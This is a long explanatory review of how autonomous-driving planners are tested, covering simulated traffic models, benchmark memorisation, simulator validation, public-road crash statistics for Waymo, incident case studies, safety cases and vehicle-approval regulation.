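Even closed-loop scores can contain a hidden reward for imitation. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested a hand-written controller on 150 recorded scenarios. On 16 safety and traffic rules that don't refer to the recording, the controller's average compliance was within 0.04 percentage points of the human driver's. That average hides some deficits, including compliance with the speed limit, which was 2.3 points lower. On two rules that measure closeness to the human's path, the controller's compliance was 10.1 points lower, so a single combined score would have made it look much less safe than it was.

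### Replacing nuPlan's rule-based traffic

nuPlan's rule-based cars respond only to the vehicle ahead in their own lane, so they ignore a car edging over to merge, then brake hard once it is in front of them. Hagedorn and colleagues found that these cars also leave large gaps and yield early, which a planner can exploit.

To measure the effect, they replaced these cars with SMART, a network trained on 150,000 recorded nuPlan scenarios. Every half second, SMART selects each vehicle's next movement from a fixed set of 1,024, based on all the traffic. Of the 13 planners they tested, 12 scored lower on Val14 and one scored the same. Planners trained by imitation lost 5.2 points on average and rule-based ones lost 2.0. On Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult scenarios, rule-based planners lost more than imitation planners, 4.5 points versus 2.8.

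The ranking changed less than the scores. The top four planners on Test14-hard stayed in the same order, but Diffusion Planner overtook GameFormer, and PlanTF overtook the rule-based IDM planner. CaRL came first in both sets. *CaRL* (2025) had already reported that its planner was the first purely learned one to beat PDM-Closed in both replayed and rule-based traffic.

Dense traffic changed the results much more. Hagedorn and colleagues repeated the lane-change tests that Hallgarten and colleagues had designed, with ten scenarios at each density. Averaging their published scores gives:

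| Traffic density | 7 learned planners: rule-based traffic | 7 learned planners: SMART traffic | 6 planners with rules: rule-based traffic | 6 planners with rules: SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 35 | 56 | 56 |
| Medium | 34 | 25 | 57 | 52 |
| High | 43 | 14 | 56 | 41 |

With rule-based traffic, density appeared to make no difference, as in Hallgarten and colleagues' original test. With SMART traffic, the learned planners' average score fell by more than half between low and high density. Four of the seven scored zero at high density, and CaRL's score fell from 66 to 29. This is the clearest evidence that yielding traffic can hide planners' weaknesses in crowded scenes.

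It is still a small test. Hagedorn and colleagues note that a lane change is often impossible in dense traffic. When it is, a good planner gives up the manoeuvre, and the planners with rules did this more gracefully.

More realistic traffic did not always lower scores. In lane changes and some turns on Val14, several planners scored higher with SMART traffic because the other cars reacted to them. The IDM planner gained 12 points when driving through pick-up and drop-off areas. With rule-based traffic, neither the planner nor the other cars accounted for vehicles in the next lane.

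### Two traffic models, opposite conclusions

*nuPlan-R* replaced the same rule-based cars with a diffusion model and reached a different result. Both studies tested the same planners on Test14-hard:

| Driver of the ego vehicle | Rule-based to SMART | Rule-based to diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |
| IDM planner | 62 → 55 | 62 → 57 |
| PDM-Closed | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
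| PlanTF | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |

The starting scores differ by at most about a point, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from the new traffic. PDM-Closed remains well ahead of both learned planners with SMART traffic, but both overtake it with diffusion traffic.

The first row scores paths that people drove on real roads, so when one scores badly in simulation, much of the loss probably comes from the simulator. By that standard, the diffusion traffic is better. But the recorded path would also score well in traffic that merely repeated the recording. *nuPlan-R* lets only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle react, and replays the rest. Its traffic may therefore stay close to the recording, which would favour planners that imitate the human driver. The published scores don't separate the effect of greater realism from the effect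 of this closeness to the recording.

Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that rules tied to the human driver's path explain part of the score changes in both studies. These rules can't be the main explanation, because the nuPlan score mostly measures collisions, road boundaries, progress, time to collision and comfort.

Learned traffic scores higher than rule-based traffic on direct measures of realism, but these measures cover only part of what matters. The usual measure comes from the Waymo "Sim Agents" benchmark, in which a traffic model generates 32 futures for a scene and is scored on how well their distribution fits what really happened (*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, 2026). *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.41 for random movement, 0.67 for the rule-based IDM, 0.74 for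 the learned model SMART and 0.80 for the recorded traffic itself.

Those recordings show how drivers responded to a human driver and include no responses to a planner that stops halfway through a turn, so a high realism score is weak evidence about such a scene. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists a joint test of realism, interaction, altered situations and long-run stability as an open challenge.

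Hagedorn and colleagues also had SMART always choose the most probable movement, to make runs repeatable. If 95% of drivers would yield at some moment, the simulated driver always yields. Sampling the movements would include the 5% who wouldn't yield, but would require running each scenario many times.

Other test designs face the same conflict between repeatable and reactive traffic. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a vision-language model to control people and vehicles, but its collision tests replay the same recorded movements for every planner. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) lets a person drive against the planner, then replays that person's driving to compare planners. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports results in replayed, rule-based and SMART traffic, so readers can at least see how much the score depends on the type of traffic.

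### Planners that overfit to their traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues tested planners against eight kinds of traffic, including aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. One planner had learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of the same network control every car. After 100 billion training steps, its collision rate was near zero among its own copies. The rate was about ten times as high in traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and it didn't steadily improve with further training.

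The choice of scenes also affected which planner did better. The self-play planner beat PDM-Closed in every kind of traffic on 1,000 scenes selected for their interactions, but lost to it in every kind on 1,000 random scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that Val14 resembles the random scenes, which are easier, because lane following with a collision check scores 92 on Val14.

Cautious traffic can also make a test harder. In their interactive scenes, PDM-Closed scored 17 among cautious drivers and 34 among aggressive ones, because hesitant cars blocked its way. The simulator doesn't yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so these scores are weak evidence of how a planner would perform at junctions that have them.

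### Fail2Drive and memorised scenarios

A planner can also adapt to the test scenarios. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) points out that researchers usually train and test CARLA planners on the same types of scenario, so a high score may reflect memorisation. Futurism quotes Geiger making the same criticism of much of the field.

Their benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and goal. One contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other changes a single thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. There are 17 new kinds of scenario. The table gives the share of routes that each model completed successfully, averaged over three runs:

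| Model | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| Average | 63.0% | 48.0% | 15.0 | 22.8% |

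The widely reported drop of 22.8% is therefore relative, and the average drop is 15 percentage points. Nearly all of the unfamiliar routes are solvable, since a rule-based driver with exact information about the scene succeeded on 95.3% of them after the researchers extended it to handle the new scenarios.

Some of the failures are hard to explain except by memorised patterns. PlanT 2.0, which is given exact object positions, scored a perfect 100 in one roadworks scenario, but removing the traffic cones and leaving the large warning sign cut its score to 0. It also swerved around a mailbox that wasn't in its way, apparently because CARLA puts cones in similar places. In another scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the ego vehicle's right of way. Replacing it with an ordinary car made SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collide more often, although an ordinary car is the most familiar object on the road.

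Other failures are weaker evidence of memorisation. All four of the better models drove into a wall across the road, but in most cases the wall carried a full-size photograph of a road, which might also fool some people. The models performed fairly well when they only had to slow down for an object that looked different. For those four, a combined measure of success rate and driving score fell by 7% in such scenarios, compared with 54% in scenarios that required new behaviour.

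Half the routes in Fail2Drive are deliberately unfamiliar, but 42% of the seven models' failures occurred on the familiar half. An OOD detector that perfectly separated the two halves would have missed all of the failures on familiar routes.

### Policies that do well on several benchmarks

A policy that had only memorised one benchmark shouldn't do well on others. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports a camera-based policy that uses the same weights on six benchmarks. KE:SAI says that on each one it performs on par with the best published policy that was trained only by imitation and not tuned for that benchmark.

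The method tries to prevent shortcuts by first training the network to drive without points marking the intended route. Later in training, it provides three such points but hides each with a probability of 91%. In about 75% of examples (0.91³), the network gets none and has to rely on the camera.

This is good evidence that benchmark scores reflect more than memorization, but it doesn't show that the policy would handle a blocked road or a roadworks site without cones. The policy's 1,800 hours of training data include 124 hours from nuPlan and about 7 hours of scenes from AlpaSim, one of the six test environments, so some of the tests were less new to it than others.

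### Checking a simulator against real driving

Engineers can validate a simulator by replaying a real drive in it. To check the vehicle dynamics, they feed in the recorded steering and braking commands and compare the simulated path with the real one. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² in the simulated acceleration makes the position wrong by 0.8 metres after 4 seconds and by 11 metres after 15. A simulator may therefore be accurate enough to test an emergency stop but not a long merge. To check the simulated sensors, engineers can compare the planner's output on recorded and simulated images of the same moment.

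Replay can't validate how other drivers would have responded to a different plan. For that, engineers need paired runs, in which the same software drives the same scenario on a test track and in simulation. Suppose 100 pairs give these results (invented numbers):

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 2 | 2 |
| **Passes in simulation** | 6 | 90 |

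The simulator's result matched the track result in 92% of pairs, but the simulator reproduced only 2 of the 8 real failures. When failures are rare, overall agreement mostly reflects easy passes, so engineers should report the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces.

Simulator results can overstate or understate how well a planner drives on the road. Gerstenecker and colleagues call robustness in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. The claim that it is necessary is doubtful for a planner that uses cameras, since the planner might fail on CARLA's artificial images and still drive well with real ones.

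An imperfect simulator can still make road data more precise, through a method that statisticians call control variates. Engineers simulate the drives that the car really made, plus a much larger set of similar drives, and compute

corrected rate = real rate − β × (simulated rate on the same drives − simulated rate on the large set)

Suppose the car braked hard in 3.0% of 1,000 real drives. The simulator gives 4.0% for those drives and 3.2% for 100,000 similar ones, which suggests that the real drives were more difficult than average. With β = 0.5, the corrected rate is 3.0 − 0.5 × (4.0 − 3.2) = 2.6%. If the simulated car brakes too often in general, both simulated rates rise, and the error largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

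The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and real results on the same drives. With the best β and a very large simulated set, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, so about a fifth as many real drives give the same precision. The method is hardly worth the effort at a correlation of 0.3, which leaves 91%. It suits frequent events such as hard braking better than crashes, which are so rare that engineers can seldom estimate the correlation for them.

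### Reconstructed and generated worlds

Neural reconstruction, as in NeuroNCAP, uses a network to render recorded scenes from new positions, so simulated images look more like real ones. The images are most reliable near the recorded path. Once the ego vehicle moves into another lane, the network must fill in surfaces that the cameras did not record, and there is no real image to compare with the result. The test is therefore least reliable after the planner makes a large error.

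Benchmark results in reconstructed scenes are hard to interpret. KE:SAI reports that its policy outperformed NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, although Alpamayo 1 had 80,000 hours of training data. The smaller policy may drive better, but it may also have benefited from training on reconstructed AlpaSim scenes, and the score alone can't show how much that training helped.

A world model predicts what happens next, often as video, from the current scene and the ego vehicle's action. Testers can use it to create situations that nobody recorded, but the same network then generates both the images and the other road users' behaviour. The video can look realistic and still contain errors that affect the test, such as a pedestrian who vanishes just before impact. Guan and colleagues' survey distinguishes realistic generation from the ability to select a safe trajectory, and lists the validation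 of world models as an open challenge.

World models learn mostly from drives without crashes, so they may generate an escape when a crash is unavoidable. Testers can check for this by starting the model from a recorded moment and giving it an action that must cause a crash, such as accelerating towards a stationary lorry 10 metres ahead. If the lorry moves or disappears, passing a test in that world model is not evidence that a planner is safe.

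## Evidence from public roads and the case for release

Testing on public roads avoids simulator errors because the traffic and weather are real. But serious crashes are rare, so showing that a system seldom causes them takes a great deal of driving.

### How many miles prove what

If a car has a constant chance r of a fatal crash in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance falls to 5% when rn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

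Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to the US fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support the same claim about the injury rate.

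These distances are minimums because they assume that none of the events being counted occurs. One death raises the bound from 3/n to 4.74/n, and the fleet then needs 435 million miles. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now covers that distance in days. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), it added 50 million driverless miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months and 8.8 billion would take 44 years, but miles driven after the first release can't provide evidence before it.

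### When the software changes

The calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini names both conditions in a mailing-list discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Companies violate these assumptions whenever they update the software or start operating in a new city.

Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death and then receives a new planner. After another 10 million miles without a death, the new planner's record shows only that its death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, which is 27 times the human rate. Any stronger claim requires an argument that the miles driven with the old planner are also evidence about the new one.

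That argument has to be very strong. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the update left the fatality rate at 1 per 100 million miles, but see a 10% chance that it raised the rate to 20. The expected rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, nearly three times the old one. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to hand-written software affects only one function, such as parking, but retraining a learned planner can change its behaviour in any scene, including those it handled well before. They can rerun old scenarios and compare the two versions in simulation, but their conclusion then depends on those tests as well as the miles driven.

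Failures in a fleet also come in clusters. Every car runs the same software, so one road layout can cause the same mistake in several cars on the same day. Ten such failures at one site are much weaker evidence about the failure rate elsewhere than ten failures in ten cities.

### Waymo's own crash figures

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash rates on surface streets, meaning roads other than freeways, with those of human drivers. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault:

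| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15% of the benchmark even if the benchmark is exact, though any rate in that range would still be a large reduction.

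The human benchmark comes from police reports and estimates of how far people drive in the same cities. Waymo raises the benchmark's injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

The geographic adjustment has a large effect in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found 1.27 for the wider urban area, or about 1.9 after allowing for unreported crashes. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from Waymo comparing itself with drivers in the busiest parts of the city. This is reasonable for a taxi service, but it makes the 90% reduction Waymo reports in San Francisco depend heavily on a statistical model. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the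 two benchmarks nearly agree once unreported crashes are added.

The breakdown by crash type is most relevant to planning. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. The published planners' simulated results at junctions would suggest a far worse record, so they are a poor guide to Waymo's system. The reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes was much smaller, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

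### The insurance institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), still a preprint in July 2026, presents the IIHS's own comparison. A federal order requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until June 2025 it covered even minor contact. Human drivers usually report only more serious crashes to the police. To make the two sets of reports comparable, the researchers read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

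Three researchers began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those on private property, under manual control or too trivial to be crashes, as well as two that lacked a description, which left 736. They judged 159 of these to be reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of the 159 involved a Waymo car without a human driver. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

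Waymo drove 50 million driverless miles in that period. The human benchmark was 901,525 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles of driving in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo had 1.28 crash involvements per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%).

The result varied by city:

| Urban area | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
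|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Two crashes are too few to draw any conclusion about Austin. The mix of cities doesn't explain the overall result. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there gives an expected 192 crashes, and Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer.

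The largest uncertainty is which crashes to count. Waymo had 372 driverless incidents among the 736. Counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, while counting only the 25 the researchers considered clearly reportable would give 0.5. For Waymo to match the human rate, the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 reportable crashes, or 45% of all those they excluded. An error that large seems unlikely, so the finding that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate is fairly secure, even if the 68% figure is too precise.

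Teoh and colleagues also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Part of this reduction arises because nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, so fewer people could be hurt. That part of the reduction benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

No Waymo crash in the sample was fatal, but this is very weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal involvements in 222 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 in 50 million miles and have a 33% chance of having none.

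### What the crash totals leave out

Both comparisons measure the whole service, including sensors, mapping, brakes, route choice and remote staff who advise the cars. A planner with a serious flaw could have a good record if the company avoids the roads where the flaw matters, or if a conventional safety check catches most of its mistakes. Neither comparison shows how often the planner's first choice was unsafe or how often a monitor corrected it.

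A car can also cause a crash without touching anything. If it pulls into a small gap and the driver behind swerves into a third vehicle, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison, because police data would not list the untouched car as involved. This omission matters for planning because a poor decision can cause harm by forcing other people to react.

A planner can also be partly at fault when its car is hit. In the 15 two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes in the IIHS study, Waymo's car was behind in 2 and in front in 13. Its rate of hitting the car ahead was 91% lower than that of human drivers, but its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower, with a confidence interval that included no difference. Unexpected braking might contribute to the crashes in which Waymo's car is hit from behind, but the published counts don't show how often it did.

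Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare automated vehicles with the human average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, but note that having fewer crashes than humans does not by itself make a system "safe". Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that comparing modern robotaxis with all cars on the road, including old ones, may largely measure the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that overall figures can make problems in unusual situations look unimportant.

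Some hazards don't involve crashes. Streetsblog USA lists robotaxis that block bicycle lanes, obstruct emergency crews or pass school buses. In July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

The IIHS result also applies to only one company. Cruise, a former competitor, had 41 driverless crashes that the researchers considered reportable or possibly reportable, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise didn't publish comparable mileage.

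### Failures in ordinary scenes

Individual cases can show what went wrong, but outsiders rarely know what was in the planner's training data, so they can only judge whether similar scenes are common on the road.

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle whose safety driver was watching her phone killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the vehicle's path. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When it finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

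The Uber report identifies problems with tracking, prediction and the response to an alarm, which is much more detail than most public records contain. A pedestrian crossing away from a junction is an ordinary event, so an OOD detector might well have classified the scene as in-distribution.

Stopped school buses are also ordinary, yet Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, in this case a software update for the whole fleet, after its cars drove past buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin had reported that violations continued after an earlier update. The public record doesn't show whether the cars failed to recognise the buses' lights and stop arms, or recognised them and planned to pass anyway. A novelty detector can't help if it reads only an object list that omits flashing lights, as PLUTO's does.

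The NTSB is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If these figures are right, the car responded well once the child appeared, but they don't show whether the planner should have chosen a lower speed when approaching the parked vehicles.

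### Failures in unusual scenes, and those in between

In October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 6 metres. The car had detected a collision, but it responded with a standard fallback that was wrong for the very unusual situation of a person trapped underneath.

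Waymo issued a recall in May 2026 after some of its cars drove into flooded roads. Water across a street is rare in most driving data, so it is a good candidate for OOD detection, at least from camera images. The press accounts don't show whether the cars failed to detect the water, underestimated its depth or planned to continue despite it.

Closed freeways are harder to classify because roadworks are common, but a ramp closure that puts a driverless car among construction crews is less common. Waymo's driverless cars had not used freeways during the period of the IIHS study, so freeways were also a new part of the operational design domain.

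Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, according to the filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026). Seven more cars entered freeway construction on 18 May. Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, which illustrates how failures cluster. Waymo restricted its freeway service and recalled 3,871 units of its driving system, according to NHTSA (2026).

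NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the events to the car giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" not recognising the roadworks, so it is unclear how many events had each cause. The first cause is a decision error, which a failure monitor might catch, but the second is a recognition error, which a better planner would do little to prevent. For these cases to be evidence for or against a monitor, the filing would also need to show whether any runtime check raised an alarm.

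Roadworks also played a part in the crash of a Xiaomi SU7 in Anhui, China, in March 2025, which killed three students. According to Xiaomi, the car was driving at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it warned of an obstacle ahead. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, within seconds of the warning. At 116 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 65 metres to stop, plus 32 metres for each second before braking begins. The warning came too late for a handover to be a realistic fallback. Xiaomi's timeline doesn't show why. The sensors may have detected the barrier late, or the software may have responded slowly to what they detected.

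### How a safety case combines the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo says it uses a safety case to judge whether its system is ready, and describes its crash statistics as a check made after the fact. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers build a safety case. The engineers begin with hazards to the whole vehicle, work out how each component could contribute to them, and give each component its own safety requirements. Independent testers check these requirements before release. While the system is in use, a monitor records violations, because a violation can invalidate the argument for release.

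For a learned planner, one claim might be that left turns across traffic don't create an unacceptable risk in a particular city. No single source of evidence is enough to support it:

| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detector results | The car notices a stated share of scenes that its tests didn't cover | The planner drives well in the scenes that the detector accepts |
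| Failure monitor results | The monitor catches a stated share of bad plans at a stated false-alarm rate | The monitor will catch kinds of failure absent from its own tests |
| Scenario tests | The planner handles the listed situations | The list is complete, or failures are rare on the road |
| Simulated failure rates | Failures are rare in the modelled traffic | Real drivers behave like the modelled ones |
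| Road data | The whole system's crash rate was low over the miles driven | A new version is equally safe, or a particular component works |

A simple calculation shows how these pieces fit together. Let q be the share of miles in familiar conditions and m the share of unfamiliar conditions that the detector misses. The expected crash rate is

q × R_familiar + (1 − q) × [m × R_unfamiliar + (1 − m) × R_fallback]

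Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of miles are familiar and simulation gives 0.5 crashes per million miles there. In unfamiliar conditions the planner has 20 crashes per million miles and the fallback has 2, and the detector misses 60% of these conditions. The total is

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2) = 0.62 crashes per million miles

A perfect detector would lower the total only to 0.52, because most of the crashes happen in familiar traffic. If the simulator finds only half of the real failures, the total rises to 1.12. The least certain number is the planner's crash rate in unfamiliar conditions, because by definition there is little data on it. If that rate is 200 instead of 20, the total is 1.7. A good safety case shows how such a number was estimated and how the conclusion would change if it were wrong.

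Road data can then test the prediction. At 0.62 crashes per million miles, a fleet should have about 3 crashes in its first 5 million miles. If it has 9, the safety case is probably wrong, because the chance of 9 or more would be about 0.5% if the predicted rate were correct. The company should stop expanding the service and find the mistaken assumption, even if the fleet still has fewer crashes than human drivers.

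The pieces of evidence must also be reasonably independent. If engineers train the failure monitor, test the planner and measure the fallback in the same simulator, one error in its traffic model can make all three look better than they are.

### Standards for making the argument

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a planner that misjudges a gap. It sorts scenarios into four areas:

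| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers reduce area 2 by fixing the failures they know about or by restricting where the car drives. They reduce area 3 by using simulation and road testing to search for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about. They must then argue that the remaining risk in both areas is acceptable.

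"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, not unfamiliar to the planner. A left turn that appears thousands of times in the training data belongs in area 3 if the planner fails there and nobody has noticed, and an OOD detector may not flag it. A snowstorm that engineers have analysed but left out of the training data is known to them but still OOD for the planner.

Engineers can estimate how often they will encounter new kinds of hazard, even though they cannot list the contents of area 3. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. Suppose 10 million miles of testing produce 400 hazardous events of 60 kinds, 20 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next hazardous event is of a new kind is then about 20/400, or 5%, so engineers should expect about two new kinds per million miles. The estimate depends on how finely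 they divide events into kinds, and it is valid only while the car and its surroundings stay the same.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts existing safety standards for road vehicles to artificial intelligence components that learn from data. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. This one covers requirements for the components, the selection and checking of datasets, testing, and monitoring after release. For a planner, engineers should be able to explain why the training data suits the intended roads and what they do when it doesn't.

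UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the US standards organisation UL, is a standard for the safety case. It contains long lists of topics that the argument must address, calls for independent assessment, and requires companies to measure whether the argument's assumptions still hold on the road. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles, so a company could follow it and still choose a level of risk that a regulator would reject.

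These standards require an argument for using a particular detector or monitor, but they don't guarantee that it is adequate. An assessor who assumes that familiar inputs are safe could still accept a weak argument.

### Who approves the car

In the UN's system, manufacturers need official approval before they sell a type of vehicle, and countries that apply the same regulation recognise one another's approvals. UN Regulation No. 157 covers only automated lane keeping. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote scheduled for June. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, track tests, road tests and reporting after release. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers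 certify their own vehicles.

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 has set approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and authorities check the manufacturer's documents and run tests. As first adopted, the rules applied to small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver used in most crash comparisons. The government planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

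In the United States, no federal agency has to approve an automated driving system's behaviour before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mainly cover equipment and crash protection. NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall if it finds a defect. Some states, including California, require permits. The recalls over school buses and freeway construction all followed failures on public roads.

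According to an opinion article in Streetsblog USA, NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. The article argues that the standards should test exceptional situations, such as a police officer whose directions conflict with a traffic light, and require manufacturers to show what the car does when its confidence drops. For a learned planner, the tests would also need to include ordinary dense traffic, where confidence can stay high even when the plan is wrong.
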